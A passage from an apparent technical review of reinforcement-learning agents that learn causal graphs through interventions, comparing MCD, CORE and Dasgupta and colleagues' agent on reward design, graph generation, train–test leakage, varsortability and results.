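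MCD's bonus isn't a change in potential, because the agent keeps it whatever happens later. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that such a bonus can change which policy is best unless further assumptions hold. Here the distortion is probably small. An edit uses a step in which the agent could have received 0.1 by intervening, so adding an arrow is worthwhile only if 2p − 1 exceeds 0.1. This raises the required confidence from 50% to 55%, ignoring the discount and anything the intervention might have revealed.

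A larger drawback of MCD's reward is that most of it arrives at the end of the episode, so the agent needs many episodes to work out which of its about 20 actions helped. With CORE, the agent learns immediately whether each edit was right, although without discounting, policies would rank the same if the total reward were given at the end.

### How CORE learns to experiment

CORE gives no reward for interventions themselves. The agent chooses each intervention and edit together, before it sees the intervention's result, so the intervention can't affect the reward for that edit and can only help with later ones.

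CORE learns this delayed benefit with Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward that follows each action. After every step, training moves the estimate Q(h, a) towards

r + γ max Q(h′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, h′ is the new history, and the maximum is over the next actions. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less. An experiment's estimated value rises if it tends to lead to histories in which the agent can make good edits.

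Suppose, for example, that the true graph is either X → Y or Y → X with equal probability, and the agent has two steps left. In CORE's main experiments, the mechanisms are linear with no noise, and variables without causes are 0, so without an intervention the system produces only zeros, whatever its graph. An agent that only observes must guess the direction, and its guess earns +1 or −1, for an average of 0. If the agent sets X to 20, Y rises to at least 10 when X causes it and stays at 0 otherwise. The agent can then add the right arrow and earn +1. The estimate for do(X = 20) therefore moves towards γ, while the estimate for observing moves towards 0.

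The agent has to try an intervention before it can discover this. CORE uses an ε-greedy rule, under which the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value but sometimes takes a random one. Early in training, these random choices provide the first informative samples. As the agent learns to use such samples, its edits improve and good experiments become more useful.

MCD can also learn to experiment without its bonus. Sauter and colleagues switched off the bonus in a test with only two systems, the fork X₁ ← X₀ → X₂ and the chain X₀ → X₁ → X₂. X₀ was random noise and the other variables copied their direct cause, so all three had the same value when the agent did not intervene. Interventions on X₀ or X₂ gave the same results in both systems, but do(X₁ = 5) changed X₂ to 5 in the chain and left it equal to X₀ in the fork.

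After five million training steps, the agent drew the right graph every time. In the 20 episodes the researchers examined, it tended to delete arrows that the two graphs didn't share, then intervene on X₁, and finally draw the graph that matched the result. With only two possible answers, it could store both graphs in its weights and needed to learn just one useful experiment. The test shows that a reward for the final graph can teach an agent to experiment, but not that the agent can work out which experiment to run on an unfamiliar system.

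### Memory and training

MCD's policy receives one observation at a time and uses a recurrent layer, a long short-term memory (LSTM), to retain information from earlier ones. The LSTM learns what to keep and what to discard at each step. It has 30 units in the three-variable experiments and 128 in the four-variable ones, and its output feeds both an actor and a critic.

Sauter and colleagues train the network with ACER, an actor-critic method that stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly. They chose it partly because it makes efficient use of each simulated episode.

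CORE gives the whole history directly to two feed-forward networks, without a recurrent layer. One network estimates the values of experiments and the other estimates the values of edits. They differ only in their outputs, and the agent takes the highest-valued option from each. Each network has a target network, a separate copy that supplies the estimate of future reward in the formula above. Training keeps this copy fixed for a while so that the target doesn't change with every update.

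CORE takes the full history as input, so it doesn't have to learn what to remember, but the input grows with the length of the episode. For ten variables, the researchers used layers of 1,024 units and 90 million training steps, compared with 128 units and two million steps for three variables. In both MCD and CORE, the input and output sizes depend on the number of variables, so a policy trained on five variables can't be applied to six.

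Newer work on research agents also uses separate components for experiments and edits. In a graph-finding task in *Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026), one component chooses interventions within a limited budget while another corrects the edges.

Sauter and colleagues found that CORE made fewer errors than MCD. They credit CORE's separate networks, more frequent rewards, direct access to the history and use of a ready-made set of training graphs. All of these changed together, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each contributed.

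### A five-variable episode

Sauter and colleagues published two episodes in which a trained CORE agent investigated a graph that was not in its training set. One of the systems had these mechanisms:

X₀ = 0.54 X₁ + 0.91 X₃ + 0.83 X₄

X₁ = 1.52 X₂ + 1.84 X₃

X₂ = 1.38 X₃

X₃ = 0, X₄ = 0

The graph has six arrows, so an empty graph starts with an SHD of 6. In the first four steps, the agent ran these experiments (the readings differ slightly from the equations because the printed weights are rounded):

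| Step | Intervention | X₀ | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | do(X₀ = 20) | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | do(X₁ = 20) | 10.7 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | do(X₂ = 20) | 16.3 | 30.3 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | do(X₃ = 20) | 60.6 | 78.8 | 27.7 | 20 | 0 |

We can work out what these numbers imply, although nobody knows what calculation the network performs on them. In step 1 no other variable changes, so X₀ has no effects. In step 2 only X₀ responds, and since no other variable could have passed the effect along, there must be an arrow X₁ → X₀. Each unit of X₁ adds about 0.535 to X₀.

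In step 3, both X₁ and X₀ change. X₀ can't have affected X₁, so X₂ → X₁ is a direct arrow. The change in X₁ is enough to explain the change in X₀, because an X₁ of 30.3 should raise X₀ to 16.2, almost exactly the reading. A direct arrow from X₂ to X₀ would have added at least 10 more, since every weight in these systems is at least 0.5.

In step 4, X₂ responds, and neither X₀ nor X₁ affects it, so X₃ → X₂ is direct. Based on step 3, an X₂ of 27.7 should raise X₁ to about 42. The actual reading is 78.8, so the other 36.8 must come from a direct arrow X₃ → X₁. Similarly, an X₁ of 78.8 accounts for 42.2 of the X₀ reading, which leaves 18.4 for a direct arrow X₃ → X₀.

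X₄ stays at 0 in all four samples, so no other variable affects it. The agent has to intervene on X₄ to find out what it affects. Under do(X₄ = 20), X₀ would rise to 16.6.

The agent's final graph contained five of the six arrows, including X₄ → X₀, and no false ones, so its rewards added up to 5. It missed X₃ → X₀. The samples from steps 2, 3 and 4 were together enough to reveal this arrow, so the agent had run the right experiments but failed to infer the arrow from the results. X₃ also affects X₀ through X₁, and the agent may have taken this indirect route as the full explanation of X₃'s effect on X₀.

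In the other published episode, the agent drew a wrong arrow and removed it at step 7. That system had a different graph, but the agent again set X₀ at step 1 and X₃ at step 4, so it may work through the variables in a fixed order. That would be sensible here because, without noise, one intervention on each variable is enough to determine the whole graph.

Sauter and colleagues found that agents with learned interventions did better than agents that picked targets at random, but the learned agents could have gained this advantage by following a fixed order. Eight random choices among four variables leave at least one variable untouched more than a third of the time. A comparison with an agent that sets each variable in turn would help show whether CORE adapts its experiments to what it finds.

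### Why only training needs the true graph

Both systems use the true graph to compute the reward during training, and use the reward only to adjust the weights. The policy's input contains samples and the agent's own actions. Once the weights are frozen, no reward is needed, so the agent can work on a system whose true graph is unknown. It runs for the fixed number of steps, with one pass through the network at each, and the final graph is its answer.

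Importantly, the reward isn't part of the input. In RL², the recurrent system from 2016, the network receives each reward as input. In CORE this would give away the answer, since a reward of +1 for adding an arrow means that the arrow is real. The agent could learn to try arrows one by one and keep those that earned a point, without using the data. It would then be useless on a real system, where there are no such rewards.

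Unlike RL-BIC, MCD and CORE need the true graph for training, but they learn a policy that can be reused. RL-BIC can also check its answer by comparing the scores of two candidate graphs, whereas a frozen MCD or CORE policy returns a graph with no measure of how well it explains the samples.

Sauter and colleagues say that CORE can be deployed on any process whose variables can be sampled and intervened on. But the policy must be able to set every variable to its chosen value, and some variables, such as the outdoor temperature, are beyond anyone's control. For others, nobody may know in advance which value would produce a clear effect.

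## Building training systems and keeping test graphs unseen

When researchers generate the artificial systems on which agents such as MCD and CORE train, some choices, such as leaving out noise, make the task easier. Others leave accidental clues to the graph that a network can learn to use but that a real system may lack. These choices also affect the test, because researchers usually take training and test systems from the same generator and hold back only certain graphs.

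### Drawing the graphs

*A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (Reisach, Tami and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to simulate a causal system. A program orders the variables and allows arrows only from earlier ones to later ones, which rules out cycles. It then shuffles the variables so that their positions don't reveal the causal order. Finally, it draws a noise level for each variable and a weight for each arrow.

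In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta and colleagues did not shuffle the variables. Their systems had five variables, with arrows only from lower-numbered variables to higher-numbered ones. Each of the ten pairs had a weight of −1, 0 or 1, which allows 3¹⁰ = 59,049 systems. The agent saw four of the variables and ran four experiments. The program then set one variable to −5, and the agent had to pick the variable that would have the highest value. The agent had to learn which connections existed and whether they were positive or negative, but not their direction, because a connection between variables 2 and 4 could only run from 2 to 4.

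For CORE, Sauter and colleagues listed all 25 graphs on three variables and all 543 on four. For larger systems they generated distinct random graphs, connecting each pair of variables with probability 0.2. This should give about two arrows per graph on five variables, but the test graphs averaged 6.2, probably because the team needed 16,000 distinct graphs and only 4,191 five-variable graphs have four arrows or fewer. Arrows connect about 60% of the pairs in CORE's test graphs with three to five variables, but under 20% in those with eight or ten. CORE's scores at different sizes therefore reflect density as well as size. A policy trained on the sparse graphs has learned that most pairs are unconnected, and would probably draw too few arrows on a dense system.

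Common generators also produce some graph shapes more often than others. Herman, Wahl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* that shapes with more possible labelings appear more often. The 25 graphs on three variables include six chains but only three forks and three colliders, so an agent that trains on all 25 equally often sees twice as many chains as forks.

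### Weights and noise

All three studies use linear mechanisms in their main experiments, but with different numbers:

| | Dasgupta and colleagues | MCD | CORE, main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | −1, 0 or 1 | −1 to 1 | 0.5 to 2 |
| Standard deviation of noise | 0.1 | 0 to 0.5, drawn for each variable | no noise |
| Value set by an intervention | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Smallest direct effect of an intervention | 5 | close to 0 | 10 |

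With weights of −1 and 1, experiment results are easy to read because every other variable averages a multiple of 5 after do(X = 5), and the noise is usually too small to make one multiple look like the next. However, these weights also make it easy to violate faithfulness, because X's direct effect on Z can exactly cancel its effect through Y. When arrows connect all three variables, this happens with half of the possible combinations of signs. The agent can still find the direct arrow by combining two experiments. For example, if do(X = 5) raises Y to 5 but leaves Z near 0, and do(Y = 5) raises Z to 5, then X must also be lowering Z directly.

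MCD's weights almost never cancel exactly, but many are weak. An intervention shifts each directly affected variable by five times the arrow's weight, and for one arrow in ten this shift is less than 0.5, the largest standard deviation of the noise. Such an arrow is easy to miss in a single sample, so even a perfect policy would miss some, and the reward penalises this as heavily as missing a strong arrow.

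Causal structure is easier to infer in CORE's main test than in either, because every variable stays at 0 until an intervention changes it. The weights are positive, so effects along different paths can't cancel, and there is no noise to average out.

Sauter and colleagues also tested CORE with noise, but the systems, as they describe them, contain a different clue. The program adds noise to variables that have causes, while those without causes stay at exactly 0. A single sample without any intervention therefore reveals every variable that has no causes, which would rarely be possible with real measurements.

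### Choosing the value of an intervention

Like Sauter and colleagues, Dasgupta and colleagues chose a value, 5, that undisturbed variables were unlikely to reach. Even in the most variable system their generator could produce, the last variable has a standard deviation of about 0.93, so 5 is more than five standard deviations from its average. They used −5 in the final question so that the agent couldn't answer by repeating results memorised from its experiments.

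A larger value makes effects stand out more from the noise. Sauter and colleagues trained CORE with values of 5 and 20. On noisy five-variable systems, the larger value reduced the average error from 2.3 to 1.2. It made little difference on noisy systems with three or four variables, or on noiseless systems with four or five.

This works well for linear mechanisms, where doubling the value doubles the effect. With other mechanisms, setting a variable to the wrong value can hide its effect. Dasgupta and colleagues also tested quadratic systems, in which the effect of a direct cause X is proportional to X + X², which is 30 when X is 5 but 0 when X is −1. An agent that always set variables to −1 would not see any averages change.

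Training with do(X = 20) also exposes a policy only to readings produced by setting variables to 20. To use the policy on a real system, someone would have to rescale each variable so that 20 is a possible value and produces effects similar in size to those in training.

### What counts as an unseen graph

Studies differ in whether they also keep relabelled copies of the test graphs out of training. A relabelled copy has the same shape with the variables in different places, such as X → Y → Z and Y → Z → X. Dasgupta and colleagues chose 12 graphs at random and held them out along with all their relabelled copies, 408 graphs in total. In MCD, Sauter and colleagues held out 7 graphs on three variables and 200 on four, but excluded only those exact graphs from training. CORE shuffled its list of graphs and split it without keeping copies together. For three variables, it put 19 graphs in training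 and 6 in the test set. For four, it put 401 in training and 142 in the test set.

There are only 6 shapes on three variables and 31 on four, so most test graphs must have copies in training. We can work out how many for CORE's three-variable split. If a fork is in the test set, the other two forks must both be among the remaining five test graphs for its shape to be new. The probability of this is 5/24 × 4/23, or 3.6%. The same calculation for every shape gives:

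| Shape | Number of labelled graphs | Probability that a test graph has no copy in training |
|---|---|---|
| no arrows | 1 | 100% |
| one arrow | 6 | 0.002% |
| chain | 6 | 0.002% |
| fork | 3 | 3.6% |
| collider | 3 | 3.6% |
| three arrows | 6 | 0.002% |

When these figures are weighted by the number of graphs, a test graph has about a 95% chance of having a relabelled copy in training. On four variables, the chance is 99.8%. On average, only 0.3 of the 142 test graphs have a new shape, and most of that average comes from the chance that the empty graph is in the test set. If MCD's test graphs were chosen at random, its figures are almost the same.

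How much the copies help depends on the network. CORE and MCD take in the variables by position, with separate weights for each input. A network of this kind that learns to recognise X₀ → X₁ → X₂ doesn't automatically recognise X₂ → X₀ → X₁, because the readings arrive at different inputs and the arrows belong to different outputs. *ACTIVA* (2025) describes a similar limitation in a model for estimating causal effects. One part of the model assumes a fixed order of variables, so it must learn from the training data which output belongs to which pair.

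Testing on unseen exact graphs is therefore a real but fairly mild test for CORE. Any given arrow appears in about 31% of the four-variable graphs, or roughly 124 of the 401 in training, so the network has had plenty of practice detecting it. Most test graphs also closely resemble graphs in the training set. Removing an arrow from a causal graph always leaves another causal graph, and 74% of all four-variable graphs are in the training set. If a test graph has four arrows, the chance that training included none of the four graphs made by removing one arrow is only 0.5%. CORE's test mainly measures whether the network can combine familiar arrows in new ways.

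The same split would barely test generalization in a network that treats all variables alike. *FoundCause* (2026) uses a permutation-equivariant network, so swapping two variables in the input only swaps them in the output. Once such a network has learned a three-variable chain in one order, it has learned it in all six, so researchers who use this design have to hold out whole graph shapes.

Small training sets can also be unbalanced. MCD's best three-variable agent made 64% of its interventions on the first variable, 36% on the third, and none on the second. Sauter and colleagues suspect that the mix of training systems caused this. Holding out 7 of only 25 graphs could have contributed, since the three variables may not have equivalent roles across the remaining 18.

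Even under the strict split, some test graphs probably had versions in training with the same arrows but different signs. The total of 59,049 counts such versions as separate graphs. Dasgupta and colleagues' graphs averaged between six and seven arrows, and a pattern of six arrows has 64 versions. Twelve such patterns would have 768 versions, but they held out only 408 graphs.

Sauter and colleagues' use of test graphs raises two further problems. For MCD, they generated ten systems for each test graph and reported scores on the first 50 systems. If they stored the systems graph by graph, those scores cover only five graphs. For CORE, they evaluated models on the test graphs during training and reported results for the best one. If they chose it by its test score, the reported errors are somewhat too low, because the best of many noisy scores is partly due to luck.

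### When variance gives away the order

A network can also do well on a new graph by using the variables' variances. As Darvariu and colleagues pointed out, variance in simulated data often grows along the arrows, because each variable adds its own noise to the variation it inherits from its causes. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) call this varsortability in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* and measure it as the share of directed paths that end at a variable with higher variance than the one they start from. At a value of 1, sorting the variables by variance gives a correct causal order, while at 0.5 sorting does no better than chance.

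Take the chain X → Y → Z, with both weights equal to 1.5 and a noise variance of 1 for each variable. The variances are:

Var(X) = 1

Var(Y) = 1.5² × 1 + 1 = 3.25

Var(Z) = 1.5² × 3.25 + 1 ≈ 8.31

Sorting these numbers gives the order X, Y, Z without any experiments. Regressing each variable on the earlier ones then shows that X doesn't help predict Z once Y is known, which leaves the correct graph. Reisach and colleagues turned these two steps into a baseline called sortnregress. It matched NOTEARS on raw simulated data, and both did far worse after the researchers rescaled every variable to a variance of 1.

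The order of the variances is weak evidence about a real system because it depends on the units. If someone records Z in units ten times as large, its variance falls to 0.083 and becomes the smallest. The reversed chain can produce exactly the same data, but only with noise variances of about 8.31 for Z, 0.39 for Y and 0.31 for X. A generator that gives every variable a noise variance of 1 never produces that system, so a network trained on its output can safely ignore it.

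Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in the linear systems that Reisach and colleagues simulated, but only 0.57 in the Sachs protein data. They also tested how often simple rules could tell a three-variable chain from its reverse, where guessing would be right half the time:

| Size of weights (positive or negative) | Sorting by variance, raw data | Sorting by variance, rescaled data | Comparing correlations, rescaled data |
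|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | 97.5% | 50.1% | 73.0% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 80.4% | 50.1% | 62.4% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 65.7% | 50.3% | 55.9% |

The last column shows that rescaling isn't enough, because it leaves correlations unchanged. In the example above, the correlation is 0.83 between X and Y and 0.94 between Y and Z, because noise makes up a smaller share of the variance further down the chain. With ten variables and weights between 0.5 and 2, the correlation rule gave the correct direction of the chain 97% of the time. In 2023, Reisach and colleagues found a similar pattern in random graphs, where the share of a variable's variance that the other variables can explain tends to rise along the causal order.

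Of the three studies, only MCD includes a deliberate guard. Sauter and colleagues drew a separate noise level for each variable to weaken the link between variance and order. For a single arrow A → B with weight w, B has the larger variance if

(1 − w²) × (noise variance of A) < (noise variance of B)

With equal noise, an effect B has a higher variance than its cause for any weight except zero. With MCD's random weights and noise, this is true about 61% of the time, compared with more than 93% for the settings that Reisach and colleagues took from common practice. This randomization therefore removes most of the clue that variance gives about a single arrow's direction, though additional causes can increase B's variance further. An MCD agent also sees only about 20 samples per episode, most of them under interventions, so it can estimate the variances only roughly.

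Dasgupta and colleagues, who published before this work, gave every variable the same noise, so variance usually grows along the arrows in their systems. This probably helped their agent little, since the variables' numbering already revealed the direction of every arrow. In CORE's main test, there is no variance to sort by until the agent intervenes.

*Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues, 2024) offers a more thorough remedy. Its program rescales each variable to a variance of 1 before using it to compute the next. In the example, Y and Z both have a variance of 3.25 before rescaling, because Z now depends on the rescaled Y. Both correlations are 0.83, so neither variance nor correlation reveals the direction. For interventions, the program keeps the scaling factors from the undisturbed system, so an intervention value of 5 would mean five standard deviations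 in every system.

Even with this method, Herman and colleagues found that the explainable share of variance tends to fall along the causal order in dense graphs. They argue that real data should show a mild tendency in that direction, and propose a generator that allows a wider range of weights and noise levels.

### A checklist for a sound split

- Group the graphs by shape before splitting them, and hold out whole groups. With four variables, a program can identify copies by trying all 24 relabellings. With only six shapes on three variables, researchers can hold out each shape in turn.
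- Treat graphs with the same arrows but different signs as one graph.
- Shuffle the variables after drawing each graph, so that position gives no clue to direction.
- Use a third set of graphs to choose settings and decide which version of the model to keep. Run the test set once, at the end.
- Draw new weights and noise for the test systems, and spread the scored systems over many graphs.
- Report the average number of arrows in the training and test graphs, along with the score of the empty graph.
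- Measure varsortability and run sortnregress on plenty of undisturbed data, as Reisach and colleagues recommend. Run the 2023 version too, which sorts by the explainable share of variance and so still works on rescaled data.
- Look for values that identify a variable's role, such as an exact 0 for every variable without causes.
- Check that the intervention value is possible in the intended application, and test the policy with other values.

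## How trained agents do on unseen graphs and unfamiliar mechanisms

Researchers have tested three reinforcement learning agents on causal graphs excluded from training. The agent from Dasgupta and colleagues (2019) had to predict the effect of an intervention, while MCD (2022) and CORE (2024) had to infer the graph.

### Predicting the effect of an intervention

In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, each episode has four visible variables and a hidden one, which has no causes and may affect several of the others. The agent first takes four information steps, setting one visible variable to 5 in each. In the quiz that follows, one visible variable is set to −5, and the agent is shown which one. The agent then picks a variable and receives its value as the reward.

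An agent that picks a variable at random earns −1.25 on average, because one of the four variables has the value −5 and the others average 0. Avoiding that variable is enough to earn about 0, and a network without memory learned only to do this. To earn more, an agent needs information about the current system. The team trained eight copies of each type of agent, froze their weights, and tested them on the 408 held-out graphs with each of the four possible quiz questions.

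The trained agents were compared with an untrained baseline that knew the exact joint distribution of the undisturbed variables. When the test set a variable to −5, the baseline picked the variable with the highest average among undisturbed cases where the first variable happened to be −5. This is the best possible strategy using correlations alone. Suppose X lowers Y, and X and Y both lower Z, all with weights of −1. Setting Y to −5 leaves X at 0 on average and raises Z's average to 5, so Z is the right answer. In undisturbed data, however, Y is very low mainly when X is high, so X averages 2.5 among cases with Y at −5. Z also averages 2.5, because X's effect on it cancels half of Y's, and the baseline has to guess between them.

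Dasgupta and colleagues first trained an agent that could not intervene. At each information step, it chose a variable and saw a sample from the cases where that variable happened to equal 5. It still earned significantly more than the correlation-only player (p = 0.00006). Its advantage came only from episodes in which the quizzed variable had a cause, because correlation and causation give the same answer in the others.

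The agent that could intervene did only slightly better overall (p = 0.06), but its advantage was clear when the hidden variable affected both the quizzed variable and another one (p = 0.00001). Intervening can distinguish a hidden common cause from a direct effect, which is generally impossible from observation alone.

The team concluded that the agent without interventions had learned the equivalent of do-calculus, rules for working out the effects of interventions from observations, but it may have learned something simpler. Arrows always ran from lower-numbered variables to higher-numbered ones, so setting variable 3 never changed variables 1 or 2 in any training or test system. The correlation-only player did not have this rule, so an agent that learned it would gain an advantage in the same episodes, those in which the quizzed variable had a cause.

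### Answering the quiz without a graph

The agent was never asked to draw a causal graph, and it can answer the quiz without one. In these linear systems, do(Y = −5) shifts every other variable by the same amount as do(Y = 5), but in the opposite direction. An agent can therefore set each of the four variables to 5 once, remember the readings, and look up the experiment on the quizzed variable. The variable that was lowest in that experiment will be highest in the quiz, apart from noise. The team chose −5 to rule out answers from memory, but an agent can still use remembered readings by reversing the sign. We don't know whether the network did this or inferred the arrows, and we can't tell from its rewards because both methods would earn about the same.

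The comparison with a second opponent, which chose its experiments at random, has a similar weakness. The trained agent earned significantly more, and the team describes its choices as "tailored". But four random choices miss the quizzed variable in 32% of episodes and cover all four variables in only 9%, while an agent that sets each variable in turn never misses one. The result shows that the trained agent learned not to waste experiments, but it could have done so without adapting them to what it had seen.

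In another version of the quiz, the question was what would have happened in the last experiment if the program had set a different variable. The program reused the noise from that experiment, so working out that noise could help an agent. Agents trained on this version earned more than agents given fresh noise (p = 0.00002), but only when several variables tied for the highest average. The averages are multiples of 5, so a reading's deviation from a multiple of 5 is mostly noise, and an agent could use it to break the tie.

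The main pattern also held with six variables, which allow about 14 million systems, and with quadratic mechanisms. These were separate training runs, so they don't show whether an agent trained on linear systems can handle quadratic ones. The lookup method also mostly works on quadratic systems, but without the change of sign, because a direct cause contributes 30 times its weight when set to 5 and 20 times its weight when set to −5.

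Two strong reinforcement learning agents did poorly in a harder environment, the 3D video game introduced in *Alchemy* (2021). In the game, potions change the properties of stones, and the program redraws the causal links in every episode. The paper calls the result "a frank and specific failure of meta-learning". *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) combined a transformer with tree search on the same benchmark. It reports that transformers can fit complex dynamics in environments where model-free reinforcement learning fails.

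### MCD on three and four variables

MCD had to produce the graph itself. It made no errors in the chain-or-fork test, but that test used the same two systems as training. In the main test, Sauter and colleagues froze the best agent and ran it on 50 systems whose graphs it had not seen. They compared it with three hand-designed algorithms, which received thousands of samples per system while MCD collected about 20. The table gives the average number of errors, counting a reversed arrow as two. The last row gives the empty graph's average over all possible causal graphs of each size and isn't from their test.

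| Method | Three variables | Four variables |
|---|---|---|
| MCD | 1.28 | 3.60 |
| NOTEARS | 2.50 | 3.72 |
| DCDI | 2.94 | 4.44 |
| ENCO | 3.18 | 3.74 |
| Random graph | 4.43 | 4.80 |
| Empty graph, all possible graphs | 1.92 | 3.71 |

On three variables, MCD made about half as many errors as the best of the three algorithms. But all three scored worse than the empty graph did on average, so beating them is weak evidence. ENCO's result is especially doubtful because it improved when the researchers gave the algorithm less data. Neither they nor an ENCO developer they consulted found a fault in the code. MCD made about a third fewer errors than the empty graph, but that figure is rough because the 50 test systems may cover only a few graphs.

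We can also work out how well an agent could do without interventions. Suppose an observer knows every independence exactly, has no other clues, and meets all 25 graphs equally often. It can identify the three colliders and the graph with no arrows. If there is a single arrow, it knows the pair but not the direction, which costs one error on average. In the class containing two chains and a fork, its best guess is the fork, which costs 4/3 on average. The six graphs with three arrows cost 3 each. The overall average is

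(4 × 0 + 6 × 1 + 9 × 4/3 + 6 × 3) / 25 = 1.44

MCD's 1.28 is only a little better, even though its interventions could in principle have revealed every arrow. But MCD had only about 20 noisy samples, while this imaginary observer has unlimited data.

On four-variable systems, MCD averaged 3.60 errors, close to the empty graph's 3.71. Sauter and colleagues report that MCD was significantly better than each of the three algorithms, but it made only six fewer errors than NOTEARS across 50 systems. There is little sign here that MCD had learned to discover four-variable graphs.

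### What MCD's interventions contributed

To measure the value of interventions, the researchers trained a version of MCD that could only observe. It averaged 2.6 errors on the three-variable systems, which was not significantly different from NOTEARS. They conclude that interventions give MCD its advantage.

The gap between 1.28 and 2.6 probably exaggerates that advantage, because the observing agent seems to have trained badly. Each MCD episode starts from a random graph, and an agent that had learned only to delete every arrow would have averaged about 1.92 on typical graphs. A well-trained observing agent should have done at least that well.

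The full agent never intervened on X₁, the second of the three variables X₀, X₁ and X₂. In principle, intervening on the other two is enough to determine the graph. Suppose the true graph contains X₁ → X₂. The agent can observe that X₁ and X₂ vary together while it holds X₀ at 5, so there must be an arrow between them. If setting X₂ has no effect on X₁, the arrow must run from X₁ to X₂.

Detecting an arrow from X₁ to X₂ by their correlation takes much more data than setting X₁ to 5 and seeing how X₂ changes. The agent averages 17 interventions per episode, about 11 on X₀ and 6 on X₂. If the arrow has a weight of 0.5 and X₁ and X₂ have equal noise, their correlation is 0.45 while X₀ is fixed. With 11 samples, a correlation has to exceed 0.60 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The agent would therefore miss many arrows from X₁ that a single experiment on X₁ could reveal.

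MCD gave a bonus of 0.1 for every intervention, even a repeated one, which helps to explain why the agent intervened seventeen times. The count therefore doesn't show that the agent found seventeen experiments useful. The interventions also left it only about three edits to repair a random starting graph. That is few for graphs that contain 4.43 errors on average, although reversing an arrow can fix two errors at once.

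The bonus can't explain why the agent avoided X₁ in particular, since it was the same for every target. Sauter and colleagues found that versions of the agent from earlier in training did intervene on X₁, so the agent had dropped a useful experiment as training went on. They suspect that the mix of training systems caused this. The bonus may have contributed by removing any penalty for repeating the same few experiments.

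### CORE from three to ten variables

CORE is the first of these agents to beat the empty graph by a wide margin. Sauter and colleagues tested it on three systems for each held-out graph, so the three-variable average of 0.50 errors per system reflects about nine errors across only 18 systems. The tests with five or more variables used 3,000 systems each. A reversed arrow again counts as two errors.

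| Variables | Random graph | Empty graph | Retrained MCD | CORE | Reduction from empty graph to CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.29 | 1.80 | 1.85 | 0.50 | 72% |
| 4 | 5.92 | 3.80 | 4.97 | 0.54 | 86% |
| 5 | 8.33 | 6.20 | 6.18 | 1.26 | 80% |
| 8 | 11.08 | 5.10 | not run | 2.04 | 60% |
| 10 | 14.85 | 7.00 | not run | 5.16 | 26% |

The ten-variable result is much weaker than the others. On average, CORE's graphs contained only about two more correct arrows than wrong ones, when there were seven to find.

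Missing information can't account for these errors. CORE's main test has no noise, and the agent has enough steps to intervene on every variable. Let E be a matrix in which the entry for row i and column j is the change in variable j for each unit of an intervention on variable i, with ones on the diagonal. If W is the matrix of weights, each entry of E adds up the effects along every directed path, so

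E = I + W + W² + … = (I − W)⁻¹

and therefore W = I − E⁻¹. The nonzero entries of W are the arrows. One intervention on each variable followed by a matrix inversion recovers the whole graph, so a score close to zero was possible at every size.

A much cruder rule is to set each variable once and draw an arrow from it to everything that changes. On three variables, this rule fails only on chains, where it adds a direct arrow from the first variable to the last. It averages 0.24 errors across the 25 graphs, which is better than CORE's 0.50. On four variables, there are more indirect effects to mistake for direct ones, and the rule averages 0.86 errors, compared with CORE's 0.54. The rule's averages cover all possible graphs, while CORE's cover only test graphs. The four-variable result suggests that CORE uses the sizes of the changes, not just which variables change, to separate direct from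 indirect effects.

### Why the retrained MCD did so poorly

In the same study, MCD did no better than the empty graph on three or five variables, and it did worse on four. Its five-variable scores had almost the same average and spread as the empty graph's (6.18 ± 0.44 against 6.20 ± 0.42), so it may have learned little more than to delete arrows.

Sauter and colleagues blame limited tuning, but training on four and five variables also hit their 25-hour limit, and larger systems were too demanding to run at all. The retrained agent also had 10 steps for three variables, half as many as in the original study. The systems themselves should have been easier than before, since they had no noise and no very weak arrows.

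The comparison therefore shows that CORE was easier to train under these conditions, but not how a well-tuned MCD would have performed. The original score of 1.28 doesn't show this either, because it comes from different systems.

### Learned experiments against random ones

Sauter and colleagues compared CORE with a version that chose its interventions at random, training each version three times on four variables. The random version averaged about 2.3 errors, which was better than the 3.80 errors for an empty graph but much worse than CORE's result. CORE also needed fewer training steps than the random version to reach a given score.

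Random choices sometimes leave a variable untouched, but this explains only part of the gap. When the random agent makes its last edit, it has seen the results of seven interventions, and on average about half a variable is still untouched. The test graphs have an average of 0.95 arrows out of each variable, so missing those arrows would add about 0.5 errors. Some confusion between direct and indirect effects would add more, but the gap between the two versions is about 1.8 errors.

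The rest may come from how CORE's networks receive its history, with the results of each step at a fixed position in the input. If the agent always sets X₂ at step 3, the result of that experiment always appears in the same position. With random experiments, it can appear in any of several positions, and the network has to learn to interpret it in each one. Learned experiments may therefore help partly because they are predictable, as well as because they are informative.

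### From linear mechanisms to interactions

In all the results so far, agents were tested on the same type of mechanism they trained on. To see whether the learned procedure carries over to other types, Sauter and colleagues used three types of system: the noiseless linear system of the main test, a noisy version of it, and one they call "interaction", whose mechanism adds the product of two direct causes to the usual weighted sum.

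Five agents each trained on one type of system with one intervention value, and were then tested on unseen graphs with all three types of system. The table leaves out the tests on noisy systems.

| Training systems (intervention value) | 3 variables: linear | 3: interaction | 4: linear | 4: interaction | 5: linear | 5: interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (5) | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 6.1 |
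| Linear (20) | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 6.5 |
| Noisy linear (5) | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 5.9 |
| Noisy linear (20) | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 6.8 |
| Interaction (5) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Empty graph | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

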